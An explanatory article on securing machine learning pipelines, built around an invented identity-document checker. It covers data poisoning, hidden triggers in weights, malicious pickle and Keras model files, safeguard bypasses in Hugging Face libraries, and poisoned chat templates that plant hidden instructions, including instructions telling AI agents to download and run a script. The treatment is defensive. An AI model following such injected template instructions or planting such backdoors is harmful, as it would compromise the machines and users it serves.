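# Securing machine learning pipelines: security testing, protection of shipped software and monitoring of deployed models

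## What a machine learning pipeline contains and who can attack it

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the set of practices and tools that organisations use to automate building, releasing and running machine learning models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit a large set of examples. MLOps grew out of DevOps, the practice among software companies of testing and releasing each change automatically. It also covers training data, repeated retraining and checks that the released model is still accurate, which ordinary software does not involve. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel et al., 2025) dates the idea to 2015 and names Netflix, Uber and DoorDash among the companies that run full pipelines of this kind.

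The security problem comes from the automation. Each step uses the previous step's output, often without anyone checking it. Someone who alters one step can therefore rely on the company's own release process to deliver the change to customers.

### One model, from data to monitoring

The example throughout is an invented company that checks identity documents for banks. The figures used in calculations about it are also invented. A person opening an account photographs a passport or identity card, and the company's image classifier labels the photograph as genuine or altered. The engineers built the classifier on ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image-recognition network that anyone can download already trained on everyday pictures. Banks send photographs to the company's server over an API, an interface through which one program queries another. The company also compiles the model into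 a phone app, which gives the customer a first verdict before any picture leaves the phone.

The pipeline starts with 400,000 photographs of documents, each labelled by a human reviewer. This stage produces a numbered version of the dataset, so that engineers can later tell which photographs went into which model. The data store is a target even for thieves with no interest in machine learning, because it holds the identity papers of real people.

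For training, the engineers download the ResNet18 file and replace its last layer, which sorts pictures into 1,000 everyday categories, with a new layer that has two outputs. They then continue training on the company's photographs. The result is a model artifact, the file used to store and share a trained model. This one holds about 11 million parameters and takes up about 45 megabytes. Loading a model file in some formats can run code on the machine, so the downloaded file warrants the same suspicion as any program from an unknown source. The training machine also holds dozens of open-source packages and the keys to the data store.

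Finished artifacts go into the model registry, the store from which the pipeline releases approved versions. It holds every past version and a record of who approved each one. Anyone with write access to the registry can largely decide what customers get.

Automated tests then run the candidate model on photographs that the engineers kept out of training, and produce a set of scores and a pass or fail verdict. The tests can detect only problems that affect what they measure. Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers poisoned a dataset by planting harmful examples in it. Poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data was enough to cause the misclassifications the attackers wanted, while overall accuracy stayed stable. In the example, that would be 40 of the 400,000 photographs. The figure may not apply to a dataset of passports, but it shows why a good accuracy score is weak evidence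 that nobody has tampered with the data.

The release stage turns the approved artifact into a package for the server and a model compiled to machine code inside the phone app. This stage also holds the keys with which the company signs its software. The company keeps control of the server copy but permanently gives up control of the app copy.

Serving is the stage at which the model answers queries. The server holds the model in memory, along with the banks' access keys and incoming photographs. Monitoring records inputs, answers and errors, and it raises an alert when accuracy falls because the photographs have changed since training, which engineers call drift. An alert often leads to retraining on recent photographs, so what strangers send today may be training data next month. Attackers have exploited this kind of retraining in malware detectors. In the VirusTotal campaign that Patel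 and colleagues describe, they kept submitting borderline samples to a shared scanning service until several commercial detectors had shifted the line between harmful and harmless.

### Four attackers, by what they can reach

Patel and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge. A black-box attacker has only the public interface, a grey-box attacker has some inside access or documentation, and a white-box attacker has full access and documentation. For deciding where to put a control, it is more useful to sort attackers by which parts of the pipeline they can reach, because the architecture of ResNet18 is public but very few people can write to the company's registry.

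A malicious supplier provides a model, dataset or software package that the company uses, or poses as someone who does. Such attackers need no access to the company's systems, because the pipeline downloads and runs what they supply. In one case, attackers uploaded a fake component of the machine learning library PyTorch to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Routine updates installed it on many machines, and it sent system information and login keys from them to the attackers' servers.

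An attacker with stolen credentials can log in as an employee or as one of the company's automated jobs. Dishonest employees belong in the same category because they have the same access, and an attacker doesn't need stolen credentials to enter a server that the company has left open to the internet without a password. Researchers at IBM X-Force, cited by Patel and colleagues, showed that someone with a valid login to Azure Machine Learning, BigML or Google Cloud Vertex AI can poison training data and steal both data and models. In the example, attackers in this category can reach more of the pipeline than any others because the photographs, registry, release keys and logs are all behind a login.

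The querying user can send photographs and read the answers. In attacks on the document checker, this user is usually a fraudster who reaches the API through a bank's sign-up page. One aim is to get an altered document accepted, perhaps with an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed so that the model gets it wrong. Another is model extraction, which means copying the model's behaviour from its answers. Researchers did this to commercial translation systems with carefully chosen queries. In the incident closest to this example, fraudsters got past the identity service ID.me by defeating both its check that a live person was in front of the camera and its identity matching. They then claimed government benefits.

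An attacker can also study the shipped app on their own phone for as long as they like, with no query limit and no log of their attempts. If they recover the model's parameters from the app, they can calculate which small changes to a photograph will change the verdict, and send only the finished forgery to a bank. Researchers at Kaspersky demonstrated the principle on antivirus software, where changes they worked out against a component on their own machine also fooled the cloud service. The document checker is more exposed because its app and its server use the same model, so query limits on the API give little protection.

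The table sets out what each attacker can do to the invented company, with the main control against it.

| Asset | Attacker | Harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded ResNet18 file | Supplier | Code runs on the training machine, or the model carries a hidden trigger | Scan the file before loading it; use a format that cannot run code |
| Open-source packages | Supplier | Keys and customer photographs leave the build machine | Fix exact versions; check packages against known vulnerabilities |
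| Training photographs and labels | Holder of stolen credentials | Identity papers leak, or the model learns to pass one kind of forgery | Limit access; record every change to the dataset |
| Model registry | Holder of stolen credentials | A swapped model reaches the banks | Verify a signature at release; require a second approver |
| Serving API | Querying user | Altered documents pass, or a rival copies the model | Test with adversarial examples; limit queries and the detail of answers |
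| Phone app | Holder of the app | The parameters leak and forgers practise offline | Obfuscate the app; leave the final decision to the server |
| Logs and alerts | Holder of stolen credentials | An attack goes unnoticed | Keep logs where ordinary accounts cannot change them |

### How to read a detection figure

Most of these controls are detectors, as is the document checker itself. Each detector has a detection rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. How to interpret these rates in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

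Suppose the company checks 50,000 photographs a day and one in 500 shows an altered document, a base rate of 0.2%. That makes 100 altered documents and 49,900 genuine ones. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the model flags 95 altered documents and 499 genuine ones. Only 16% of its flags are right, and five in six land on an honest customer. In general, for a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a base rate b, the share of correct flags, or precision, is

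d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the company cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision rises to about 66%. If forgery instead becomes ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, precision drops to about 2%. Attacks on a pipeline are presumably much rarer than forged passports, so a detector that scores well in the laboratory can still give its operators far more false alarms than real ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a checker that passed every document would be right 99.8% of the time while catching no forgeries.

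Published results also need to be adjusted for how common attacks are in practice. Patel and colleagues cite a detector of attacks on industrial control networks with 99.49% accuracy, 99.23% precision and 99.75% recall (detection rate). These figures are consistent only if about half of the test cases were attacks, and they imply a false-positive rate of nearly 0.8%. On a network where one event in 500 is an attack, only about one in five of the events the detector flags would be an attack.

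A model that catches every altered document in a test may still miss some later. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it catches all n documents in independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n when n is large, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate may still be as high as 1%, which would let through about one document a day if 100 altered documents arrived daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials.

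The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 forgeries made from one template are closer to a single trial than to 300. It also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, whereas an attacker looks for cases the tester left out. The bound is therefore sound for accidental failures but optimistic when someone is attacking the system.

### The published frameworks and their evidence

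Several organisations have tried to classify attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of them called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an intrusion, and techniques, which are the methods for achieving those aims. It links many of the techniques to documented incidents and to exercises by red teams (testers who play the attacker).

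In the January 2026 revision of their survey, Patel and colleagues group the ATLAS techniques under three headings (design and setup, model development and evaluation, and operations) and list matching defences. Their summary of attacks covers 29 techniques, only eight of which they class as traditional IT problems, including phishing and the abuse of valid accounts. They name an incident or a demonstration for 26 of the 29. These examples are decent evidence that the attacks work, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen, since many, such as the break-in at Azure's machine learning service, were the work of researchers or red teams.

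The evidence for the defences is thinner. The survey lists 35 of them and gives 34 an entry under "empirical validation", but most of these entries point to vendors' pages. The support for cleaning training data is an Amazon page that explains what data cleansing is, and the support for scanning model files is a scanner's own project page. The outcomes the survey does cite mostly concern general IT security. In a study of Microsoft Azure Active Directory users, a second login factor cut the risk of a compromised account by 99.22%. This bears directly on attackers with stolen credentials, though organisations that switch the feature on may also be more careful in other ways. The nearest thing to a result for a whole framework comes from case studies of Panchumarthi's DevSecMLOps (2025). The survey reports that they showed better detection of vulnerabilities and fewer false positives, but gives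 no figures. Patel and colleagues themselves complain that many firms rely on laboratory-style tests that do not reflect real attacks.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework that divides the work among eight roles, from business stakeholder to a dedicated SecMLOps engineer who runs security tests and responds to incidents. It lists each role's duties and the security knowledge it requires, though the knowledge entries for data scientists and data engineers appear to be swapped. For each phase of the pipeline, the paper then goes through the six threats of STRIDE, an established checklist that runs from spoofing to elevation of privilege. Its evidence is one worked case, in which a pedestrian detection system was exposed to several attacks and the researchers measured how much the defences reduced performance. Such an experiment can show that particular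 defences help a particular model, but it would take a comparison between companies to find out whether those that appoint all eight roles suffer fewer breaches.

The most practical of the four is *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide published in August 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It divides the pipeline into nine stages, starting with planning and including continuous retraining as a separate stage, and lists who is responsible at each. It also places ten standard machine learning threats, from a list by the security community OWASP, at the stages where they arise. Supply-chain attacks appear at every stage except monitoring, which is a fair argument for starting with the supplier. The guide argues by analogy that machine learning teams should move security checks to the start of their work because software teams gained from doing so.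 That is plausible, but the guide does not include an evaluation.

For the document checker, then, these frameworks are best used as checklists to avoid omissions. The decision to adopt any one control must be based on tests of that control.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes part of this work a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not set a detection rate or a number of tests. Article 72 requires providers to document and carry out post-market monitoring, in proportion to the risk, by collecting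 and analysing data on the AI system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The invented company may well fall outside both articles. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, exempts biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A small change of purpose, such as scoring applicants for credit, could bring the company under them.

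The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recital 40 replaces the original start date of 2 August 2026 with 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same two dates for the amended Article 113. The delay covers the chapter sections that contain Article 15 and the definition of high-risk systems. Article 72 is elsewhere in the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so on a natural reading it has no practical effect until the definition applies. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

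The European Union has also amended the AI Act so that a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under another change, a system already on the market before its start date under the Act comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. MLOps pipelines are built to change systems often, but Recital 39, which explains the exemption, gives no test for whether retraining a model changes its design.

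## Checking downloaded models before running them

The file format largely determines whether the downloaded ResNet18 file can run code when a machine loads it. Some formats hold only the model's numbers, while others hold instructions that the computer runs to rebuild the model.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model is a set of objects in a computer's memory. Turning those objects into a file is called serialization, and loading reverses it. Pickle, Python's built-in tool for both, writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loader carries out in order. Some of these instructions can call a function from any Python module on the machine, using values from the file. These calls normally create arrays, known as tensors, and fill them with the model's parameters, but an attacker can write a file whose calls start another program or open a network connection.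 That code runs before the model processes any input, with all the access rights of whoever opened the file.

Pickle works this way by design, so no patch can remove the risk. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) note in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. Yet PyTorch's ordinary model files, with endings such as .pt, .pth and .bin, usually contain a pickle. Researchers at the security company Rapid7 traced an account on Hugging Face, a popular public hub for sharing models, that had uploaded PyTorch files carrying remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider control of the machine.

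Many repositories on the hub include Python files alongside the model file, often because the model has a new architecture that the standard libraries don't yet support. Hugging Face's loading libraries can download and run these files, but only if the user switches on a setting called trust_remote_code. Switching it on lets the uploader run any code on the user's machine, as a pickle file would. ResNet18 doesn't need this extra code because PyTorch's companion library torchvision already contains the architecture, so the company only has to obtain the weights.

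### What weights-only formats remove and leave open

A safetensors file contains only a model's parameters and a header listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The loader copies the parameters into memory without running any code from the file. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, lacks this protection because its loaders read the parts listed in the header and ignore anything after them.

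Digregorio and colleagues argue that sharing only a model's weights shifts the trust problem to the other parts needed to run the model: the architecture, any custom layers, the code that prepares the input and the packages that all of these depend on. Those parts arrive separately, and any of them can contain malicious code.

Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. GGUF files include the template, while safetensors releases keep it in a separate file. An attacker who changes the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. The attack works without escaping the template's restricted environment, because templates normally add text.

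A model's weights can also contain a hidden trigger, which no file format can rule out. Checking for one requires testing the model itself. Weights can hide malware too. The EvilModel research of 2021, which Düzgün cites, hid it in the least significant bits of a model's parameters. Data hidden this way does nothing until another program extracts it.

### Two safeguards that failed

Keras, another machine learning library, has its own .keras format and a safe mode that is supposed to stop model files from running code. In early 2025, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities made it possible to bypass this protection. A .keras file describes the components of a model, and Keras looks up each component and creates it. An attacker could abuse this lookup to run any code they chose, even with safe mode on and without storing code in the file.

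Hugging Face then added detection rules from the security company Protect AI that identified the flaw by name. Weeks later, other scanners on the hub still missed files that used it, according to Digregorio and colleagues. They searched the vulnerability catalogue and found seven Keras flaws that this kind of attacker could exploit. One of them, CVE-2025-9906, lets a file turn safe mode off while Keras is loading it.

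Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three vulnerabilities in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. All three arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another.

- Under CVE-2026-44827, the loader would run a file that the check did not flag.
- CVE-2026-45804 let an attacker alter the repository between the check and the load, a gap of about 0.3 seconds.
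- CVE-2026-44513 covered three variants, one of which bypassed the check entirely when the model came from a copy on the user's own disk.

The security firm Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed all the identified variants on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its findings on 27 July, days after that month's intrusion at Hugging Face, which used a different route. The library is downloaded about seven million times a month, and the trust setting offers little protection on older versions. The local-copy variant is the most awkward for careful companies, because keeping an internal copy is otherwise good practice.

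### Scanning, restricted loading and sandboxes

The easiest defence is a model scanner, which inspects the file without running it. For a pickle, the scanner lists the functions the file would call and compares them with known dangerous ones or with a list of trusted ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads, including general antivirus tools and Protect AI's ModelScan. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of trusted libraries.

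Scanners that look for known malicious patterns miss new ones and sometimes miss known ones too. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious PyTorch files that passed the hub's checks and apparently stayed up for more than eight months. The pickles inside were damaged. The scanner reported an error when it reached the damage, but it didn't flag the dangerous functions earlier in the file, which would have run before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. Anyone using such a tool should treat an error as a failed check.

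A restricted loader still reads the pickle but blocks calls to anything outside an approved set. PyTorch's weights_only mode allows only the functions needed to load weights. PickleBall, a research tool, tailors the set to the model by analysing the source code of the library that produced the file and working out which operations such a file needs. It blocks the rest at load time. Both tools work only on pickles and only during loading.

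The third defence is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it does to the machine. This takes the most effort, but it can reveal attacks that no scanner has a rule for and attacks that start after the model loads. ModelTracer, an earlier tool of this type, looks for a few suspicious events, such as opening a network connection or starting a program.

### How MOAT works

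Digregorio and colleagues' method, MOAT, reverses ModelTracer's approach. The analyst lists what harmless models do and treats everything else as suspect. A short list can cover thousands of PyTorch models because they run through the same library code and use the machine in much the same way. The approach would fail for software in general, because legitimate programs such as text editors and web browsers behave very differently from one another.

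The method first separates loading, inference (answering queries) and training. Each phase gets its own list, because an action that is normal in one may be unusual in another. In the prototype, RE-MOAT, a controlling program first completes the routine preparation, such as importing libraries and looking for a graphics card. It then signals the start and end of the phase, and the monitor records only what happens in between.

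Loading libraries beforehand can prevent false alarms. ModelTracer flagged one harmless model because a library the model depended on opened a network socket while starting up. RE-MOAT had already loaded that library and raised no alarm.

The monitor then translates system calls into actions. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for instance to open a file. The same call can serve different purposes. For example, mmap may reserve memory or give access to a file, and clone may start a thread or a separate process. RE-MOAT uses the details of each call to tell these purposes apart. It also considers which file is involved, so reading model.pt and reading the system's password file count as different actions.

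To build the allowlists, the researchers generated 600 harmless models, 100 in each of six categories, and added about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They recorded what these models did and checked by hand whether an attacker could abuse each action before approving it. The finished lists have between 4 and 21 entries each and cover loading and inference for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. The researchers did not build or test a list for training. They estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add loading and inference for a new framework.

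While the model runs, the monitor compares every action with the list for that phase and logs any violation, with details such as the file path. On a laptop, this added at most about 2.3 seconds of preparation and 3.2 seconds of monitoring on average, which is negligible for a check that happens once per download.

### What the tests of MOAT found

The researchers first tested RE-MOAT on 31 proofs of concept, or working demonstrations of an attack. These came from eight published vulnerabilities, a Keras weakness that was not yet public, and TensorAbuse, an earlier technique that misuses ordinary TensorFlow functions during inference. To imitate a defender seeing each flaw for the first time, the researchers ran old, vulnerable versions of the libraries or turned off the protections added since. RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks, but these are far from independent trials because they rest on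 ten weaknesses and reuse the same four attack goals.

The second test measured false alarms on real files. The researchers extracted 88,789 PyTorch and Keras artifacts from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They excluded the 12% that needed extra packages and tested only the loading step for the remaining 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running system commands to giving an outsider remote control. The researchers did not inspect the unflagged files, so the share of malicious files in this collection is at least one in about 3,400.

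For the third test, the researchers took the dataset behind PickleBall, dropped three models that would attack only Windows, and compared six tools on the remaining 334. The dataset's creators had labelled 21 of these models malicious, but Digregorio and colleagues consider them harmless to the host computer and relabelled them. Eighteen do little more than print a message, and the other three fail to run anything harmful. The table gives each rate under the original labels, then under the new ones. Both sets of rates include the correction of one clear labelling error.

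| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scan for known patterns | 6.3% / 12.7% | 8.8% / 8.5% |
| Fickling | List of trusted libraries | 37.8% / 42.5% | 0% / 0% |
| PyTorch weights_only | Restricted loading | 37.8% / 42.5% | 0% / 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading, fitted to the model | 20.5% / 26.5% | 0% / 0% |
| ModelTracer | Watch for suspicious events | 0.4% / 0.4% | 47.5% / 28.8% |
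| RE-MOAT | Watch for anything off the allowlist | 0% / 0% | 26.2% / 0% |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels. Those labels are reasonable for judging whether a file harmed the computer, but the original labels are more useful for deciding which files to admit. There is no reason for a ResNet18 file to print a message while loading, and someone who could plant that command could have planted a worse one. Judging by the counts, ModelScan flagged 19 of the 21 disputed models and PickleBall flagged all of them, which is a good reason to use a static check and a sandbox together.

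The high false-positive rate for weights_only in the table mostly reflects files that store more than weights, which the mode is not meant to load. ModelScan's miss rate was measured on malicious files that have been public for some time, so the tool is likely to do worse against a new technique. The sample is also small, with 59 malicious models under the new labels. By the rule of three, a tool that catches all 59 could still miss about 5% of similar ones.

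MOAT's threat model covers only attacks on the machine that runs the model, so it excludes attacks on the model's predictions, such as poisoning. A ResNet18 file that loads without doing anything suspicious but later helps the document checker accept one type of forged passport would pass every test described here. RE-MOAT also has no defence against malware that detects the monitoring and stays inactive. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model files in circulation that did this.

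### The incidents of 2026

Most of the incidents that researchers reported in 2026 needed no new flaw in a loading library. Ali, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, describes a file posing as a well-known language model. It appeared on 27 March, and Hugging Face removed it after a report three days later. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) describes another case, dated 5 May, in which loading a pickle file started a shell, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The repository was already flagged as "unsafe", but anyone could still download it. A warning on the hub therefore protects only users who read it or whose pipelines act on it.

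The fake Privacy Filter appears to have reached a much larger audience. OpenAI had released the genuine model in April to find and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a near-copy under the account name Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the instructions were to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. A scan of the model's weights would have missed the malicious code because it was in the script.

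The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. The episode shows that popularity is poor evidence of safety. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories, uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same script.

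The widest search of the year took place on 26 November, when Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The report, published the next day, gives a total of 2,428 downloads for the five models. Its title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text includes the caveat that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

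One account, Mir2k, had appended a Windows trojan to two models, after the point where loaders stop reading. It uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, then changed the templates on 26 November. After that, the models began their answers with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. The other account, timdedid, published three models whose templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. In both cases, loading the file alone did no harm.

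These files would have been hard to catch with the defences above. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag them in the researcher's tests. A sandbox would probably also have shown an ordinary load, since the harm began only when a person or an agent ran the command. Reading the template is more promising. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads a poisoned template can spot the added logic, but few users treat templates as code that needs review.

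Sandbox evasion is also less hypothetical than it was. Both the password stealer in the Privacy Filter case and the Mir2k trojan checked for virtual machines before running their payloads. These checks ran only after the malware had started as a separate program, so neither case directly contradicts what Digregorio and colleagues observed about model files.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but according to Faisal they had already been downloaded 2,807 times. Cornelißen reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that an identical copy of one file was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another service for distributing models.

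Five is best treated as a minimum, because the scan covered one hub on one day and could find only what its rules described. *Canary*, a self-published audit, reports 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models, but its broader definition includes templates that suppress content.

The count also leaves out repositories that serve only as bait. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign on 29 and 30 November in which attackers used 3,501 demo pages on Hugging Face and at least 201 model repositories to lead visitors to malware on other sites.

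### False alarms at the scale of a hub

Faisal reports that the November scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. Five were malicious, or about one in 45,000. A scanner that caught all five and had a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still flag about 226 harmless repositories, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. If malicious templates were as common as the *Canary* audit suggests, there would be about 29 real cases, and 11% of the alarms would be correct.

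Protect AI has scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3% of the models, according to The Next Web (2026). RE-MOAT confirmed malicious behaviour in about 0.03% of the files it tested. The two collections differ, and the true rate in the second could be higher, but most of the 51,700 flagged models are probably not malicious.

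MOAT's hub test suggests that far fewer false alarms are possible. MOAT raised no false alarms on about 78,000 harmless files, which by the rule of three puts its false-positive rate below roughly 0.004%. Across the GGUF repositories, that would mean at most about nine false alarms. This estimate assumes that the samples are comparable, which is doubtful because the test included no GGUF files. It also doesn't cover missed detections, and a tool that watches loading might have missed all five real cases.

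A small user such as the company can use a much stricter check than a hub can, because it has far fewer false positives to investigate. If the company downloads 20 harmless models a year, a tool with PickleBall's false-positive rate of 20.5% would block about four of them, which an engineer could look into. At the same rate, a hub checking the GGUF repositories would block more than 46,000 models.

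### An admission procedure for the ResNet18 file

The company can put these checks together as follows.

1. **Start with the publisher.** Follow the link in torchvision's official documentation instead of searching a hub by name. If the file does come from a hub, check who runs the account and ignore downloads and likes.

2. **Fix the exact version.** Record the commit, which identifies one state of the repository, and the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Compare the hash with the publisher's if there is one.

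3. **Isolate the file.** Move it to a sandbox that has no network connection, company keys or customer photographs.

4. **Check the format and size.** Choose safetensors if it is available, and refuse any repository that needs its own code. The original ResNet18 has about 11.7 million parameters at four bytes each, so the file should take up about 47 megabytes. A large difference needs an explanation.

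5. **Run a static scanner.** Treat an error or a skipped file as a failure. The hub's own scan is not a substitute: Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face checks only files under 2 gigabytes for malware. ResNet18 is well below that limit, but many language models are not.

6. **Load it with restrictions.** If only a pickle is available, use a current version of PyTorch with weights_only switched on. Check that the names and shapes of the tensors match torchvision's ResNet18, then save them as a new safetensors file. Only the new file leaves the sandbox.

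7. **Watch what it does.** Trace system calls while the model loads, classifies a few hundred pictures and goes through a short training run. The training run matters because the company will retrain the model. With no tested allowlist for that phase, an engineer has to review the log by hand. An attempted network connection, an unexpected new program or a read outside the working folder stops the admission.

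8. **Reject first and investigate afterwards.** Most alarms will be false, but clean copies of ResNet18 are easy to find, so a wrong rejection costs little.

9. **Store the approved file internally.** Put it in the model registry with its hash, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. Training jobs should take the file only from there.

Each new version has to go through the whole procedure again. Mir2k changed its chat templates two to four days after uploading the models, so a company that approved the first version and then updated automatically would have received the malicious one. Checking the hash keeps such a change from going unnoticed, but Cornelißen warns that this cannot show that the approved file was harmless to begin with. The hash also doesn't identify who made the file; that requires a signature.

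## Signing models and recording where they came from

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key, called the private key. The signer uses this key to create signatures, and anyone can check them with a mathematically linked public key. Because a model usually consists of several files, its signature has to cover all of them together.

### Signing and checking a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models of any type or size.

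1. List every file in the model's folder.
2. Calculate the hash of each file and write the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with the private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, check the signature with the public key and confirm that the key belongs to the expected signer.
5. Hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest. Refuse to load the model if a file has changed, is missing or isn't on the list.

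The document checker's folder holds the weights, a file of labels and a file of instructions for cropping and scaling photographs. The small files need signing too, because an attacker who swapped the two labels would reverse every verdict without changing the weights.

Suppose someone with a stolen login replaces the weight file in the registry with one that accepts a certain kind of forgery. The release job then finds this (hashes invented and shortened):

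| File | Hash in signed manifest | Hash at release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e… | e94b… | Mismatch |
| labels.json | 03fa… | 03fa… | Match |
| preprocess.json | b852… | b852… | Match |

If an attacker uses a stolen login to replace a model in the registry, the model's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, and the job stops. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the old signature no longer matches. The attacker can then sign the new manifest with a different key, which produces a valid signature from the wrong signer. A pipeline that only checks whether a valid signature exists would accept it, so the company has to specify whose signature it expects. It should keep that setting outside the registry, where the stolen login can't change it.

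An attacker could also replace the current model with an old version and its genuine signature. All five steps would succeed, and the banks would receive a model with any weaknesses that later retraining had fixed. The release job can prevent this by requesting one approved manifest by its own hash.

### Signing without keeping a key

A thief who copies a private key can sign anything until the company notices and replaces the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this by using keys that last only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for machine learning pipelines.

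The training job obtains a token from a login provider that confirms its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them undetected. The log entry shows that the certificate was valid when the model was signed, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

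The company can also check the log for signatures made in its name without its knowledge, but someone has to monitor it. A company that would rather not publish its release dates can run a private copy of Sigstore.

### What provenance adds

A signature identifies who released a model but doesn't show how they made it. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model as long as the training infrastructure wasn't compromised. The training data must also be sound, because if an attacker had poisoned 40 of the company's 400,000 photographs, the training job would still sign the resulting model and every check would pass.

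Provenance is a signed record of how someone produced an artifact. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), provenance in the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) format covers the build system's identity, instructions and settings, and the hash of every build input. For the document checker, the record covers the dataset version, the approved ResNet18 file, the training code, the exact packages and the training machine.

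This record would not expose the 40 photographs either, but it would let the company reject a model trained on an unapproved dataset. If the poisoning was discovered later, engineers could also use the record to find every model trained on the same photographs.

SLSA grades build provenance by how hard it is to fake. Level 1 only requires the record to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a verifier can check which repository and build system a package came from. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key. According to SLSA (2026), the project's own analysis of an attack that May, at Level 2 the verifier trusts each developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 the verifier trusts the build platform.

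A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. CycloneDX, a common format, has a machine learning version that lists the parts of a model, so a verifier can look up whether any of them has a known flaw. But Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and its rival SPDX document a model's origins without providing a cryptographic way to verify them. Signing the inventory would show who wrote it, but not whether they left anything out.

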